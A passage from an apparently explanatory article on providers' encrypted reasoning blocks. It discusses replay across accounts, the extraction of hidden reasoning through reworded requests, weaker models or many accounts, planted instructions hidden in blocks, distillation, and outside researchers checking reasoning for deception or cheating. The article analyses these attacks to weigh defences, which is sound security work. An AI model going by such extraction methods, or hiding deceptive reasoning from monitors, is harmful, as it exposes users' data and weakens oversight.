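This would also stop customers from resuming old sessions with the reasoning intact, such as a long task paused for a few weeks. To soften the effect, the team proposes a fixed period in which the server accepts both formats. During this period, customers could exchange their old blocks for ones in the new format once the provider confirmed that they owned the original session. Old blocks in public logs would remain readable until the period ended.

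Confirming who owns an old block could be difficult if the block doesn't identify its account and the provider keeps no records for that customer. But the blocks may contain more information than the team assumed. In February, OpenAI's server could identify a mismatched organisation. Anthropic now says that several newer Claude models can ignore blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing, which requires the server to identify the account that produced the block.

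The paper doesn't report that any provider has retired its keys, and Anthropic's two documents about preserved thinking don't mention doing so. Current Claude models can read blocks from Opus 4.8, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic has retired the old key, because Opus 4.8 could now be producing blocks with a new one. Until a provider confirms that it has retired the old keys, people who posted logs should assume that strangers may one day read the blocks in them.

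Anthropic also gives customers a more precise rule for cleaning a log. When they remove a secret, personal data or a planted instruction, they should also remove every reasoning block after the first place it appears. Any later block might repeat the secret or contain the model's thoughts about the instruction.

### Alternatives to encrypted blocks

Providers could avoid many of these problems by keeping the reasoning on their own servers and giving the customer only a random identifier. A posted log would then contain nothing to decrypt, and the provider could delete the reasoning later. Storage need not be very expensive, since a billion blocks of 4,000 tokens would take up about 16 terabytes at about four bytes per token. The greater obstacles are that the service would become more complicated and that providers have promised some customers not to retain their data.

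Panfilov and colleagues overstate the case when they write that storage on the server "fundamentally precludes" replay and extraction. Ben could still send Ann's identifier from his own account if the server didn't check who owned it. Ann could also continue her stored conversation with a weaker model, if the provider allowed that, and ask it for the reasoning.

Another option is to delete the reasoning after each turn. The team notes that several providers support this and that recent Qwen models have a setting for it. Deletion may do little harm in ordinary chat. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, customers strictly need to return the blocks only when the model uses tools. But in the taxi task, the model would lose its record of why it had checked the flight before it booked the car. It might reconstruct this from the visible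 messages, but the customer would pay for the extra reasoning.

As a compromise, a provider could make blocks expire after a day or a week, which is long enough for most tasks. OpenAI's blocks already appear to contain the time they were made. Expiry would make old logs unreadable without a change of key, but it would inconvenience customers who pause their work for longer.

The team also recommends training models to refuse any request to copy out their reasoning, even when the block is valid. No restriction on blocks can replace this training, but training is a poor defence by itself. A provider has to train every model that can read the blocks, because attackers will choose the most compliant one. They will also keep rewording their requests, as they did when they asked Claude for translations.

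Finally, a provider could show customers the reasoning. Ann could then search it for passwords before posting a log, and she or a monitoring program could notice a planted instruction. The provider could still attach a tag to the readable text so that nobody could alter it.

### Whether to hide reasoning at all

The commercial case for hiding reasoning has some experimental support. 许 reports that Anthropic trained a model on complete reasoning from Opus 4.8 and it scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Training on summaries instead gave 71.8 percent, or 43 fewer problems solved. Without the model's score before training, it is hard to tell how much either kind of data helped, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that exact reasoning is more useful to a copier on coding tasks.

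The safety case for hiding reasoning depends on what people do with a copy that lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Zhipu of distilling American models' abilities in cyberattacks and defence, and OpenAI also describes protecting exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety. If a copied model would be much less capable without the exact reasoning, hiding that reasoning delays the copy's misuse. The argument is weaker if a copier can get most of the benefit from answers and summaries.

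Hiding reasoning also creates risks for customers. It can contain private data or planted instructions that they can't see, and the summaries they get can be misleading. In their account for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues say encrypted reasoning suits the companies selling the models while leaving users exposed. Better context binding removes much of the danger from strangers, but customers still can't see their own data.

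The team also objects that if only a provider's staff can read the reasoning, nobody else can look for signs of deception or cheating in it. Outside researchers could briefly do so in July, until the repairs ended their access. Panfilov and colleagues report that many of these researchers used recovered reasoning to test ideas they could previously check only against summaries. Setting aside the providers' commercial concerns, the team thinks open access would be better for safety because many more people would be checking the reasoning.

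This doesn't fully answer OpenAI's original reason for hiding reasoning, because a company may feel pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable if customers can read it. The benefit of having more readers depends on developers resisting this pressure.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. That would give researchers material to study while protecting the newest work. But Anthropic's experiment used Opus 4.8, which was no longer its newest Opus model when the results came out, and the reasoning was still valuable to someone trying to copy the model. Providers would probably have to wait until open models had caught up with an older model before they stopped encrypting its reasoning, and by then researchers might learn less from it about current systems.

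The team also proposes a smaller step, in which providers would tell customers when a block contains personal data. If a provider marked the block in which the model had repeated Ann's password, she would know to delete the block, and a distiller would learn nothing useful from the mark.

### Why the reasoning is only partly hidden

Even if context binding were implemented perfectly, Ann could still ask Opus 5.5 a question, send the block back in the same conversation from the same account, and ask the model to repeat the reasoning in it. Every check would pass because blocks are supposed to be sent back this way, and the model can write out any text it can use.

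Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden". Unless a model can resist every attempt to extract its reasoning, the encryption protects that reasoning only outside the provider's servers.

The repairs make the attempt harder. Where a provider prevents transfers to weaker models, Ann has to persuade a well-trained model directly, in requests that the provider can monitor. She may still succeed occasionally, and a distiller with thousands of accounts can try many wordings. If the reasoning block is tied to Ann's account, a jailbreak won't help Ben, because the server never gives the text to the model.
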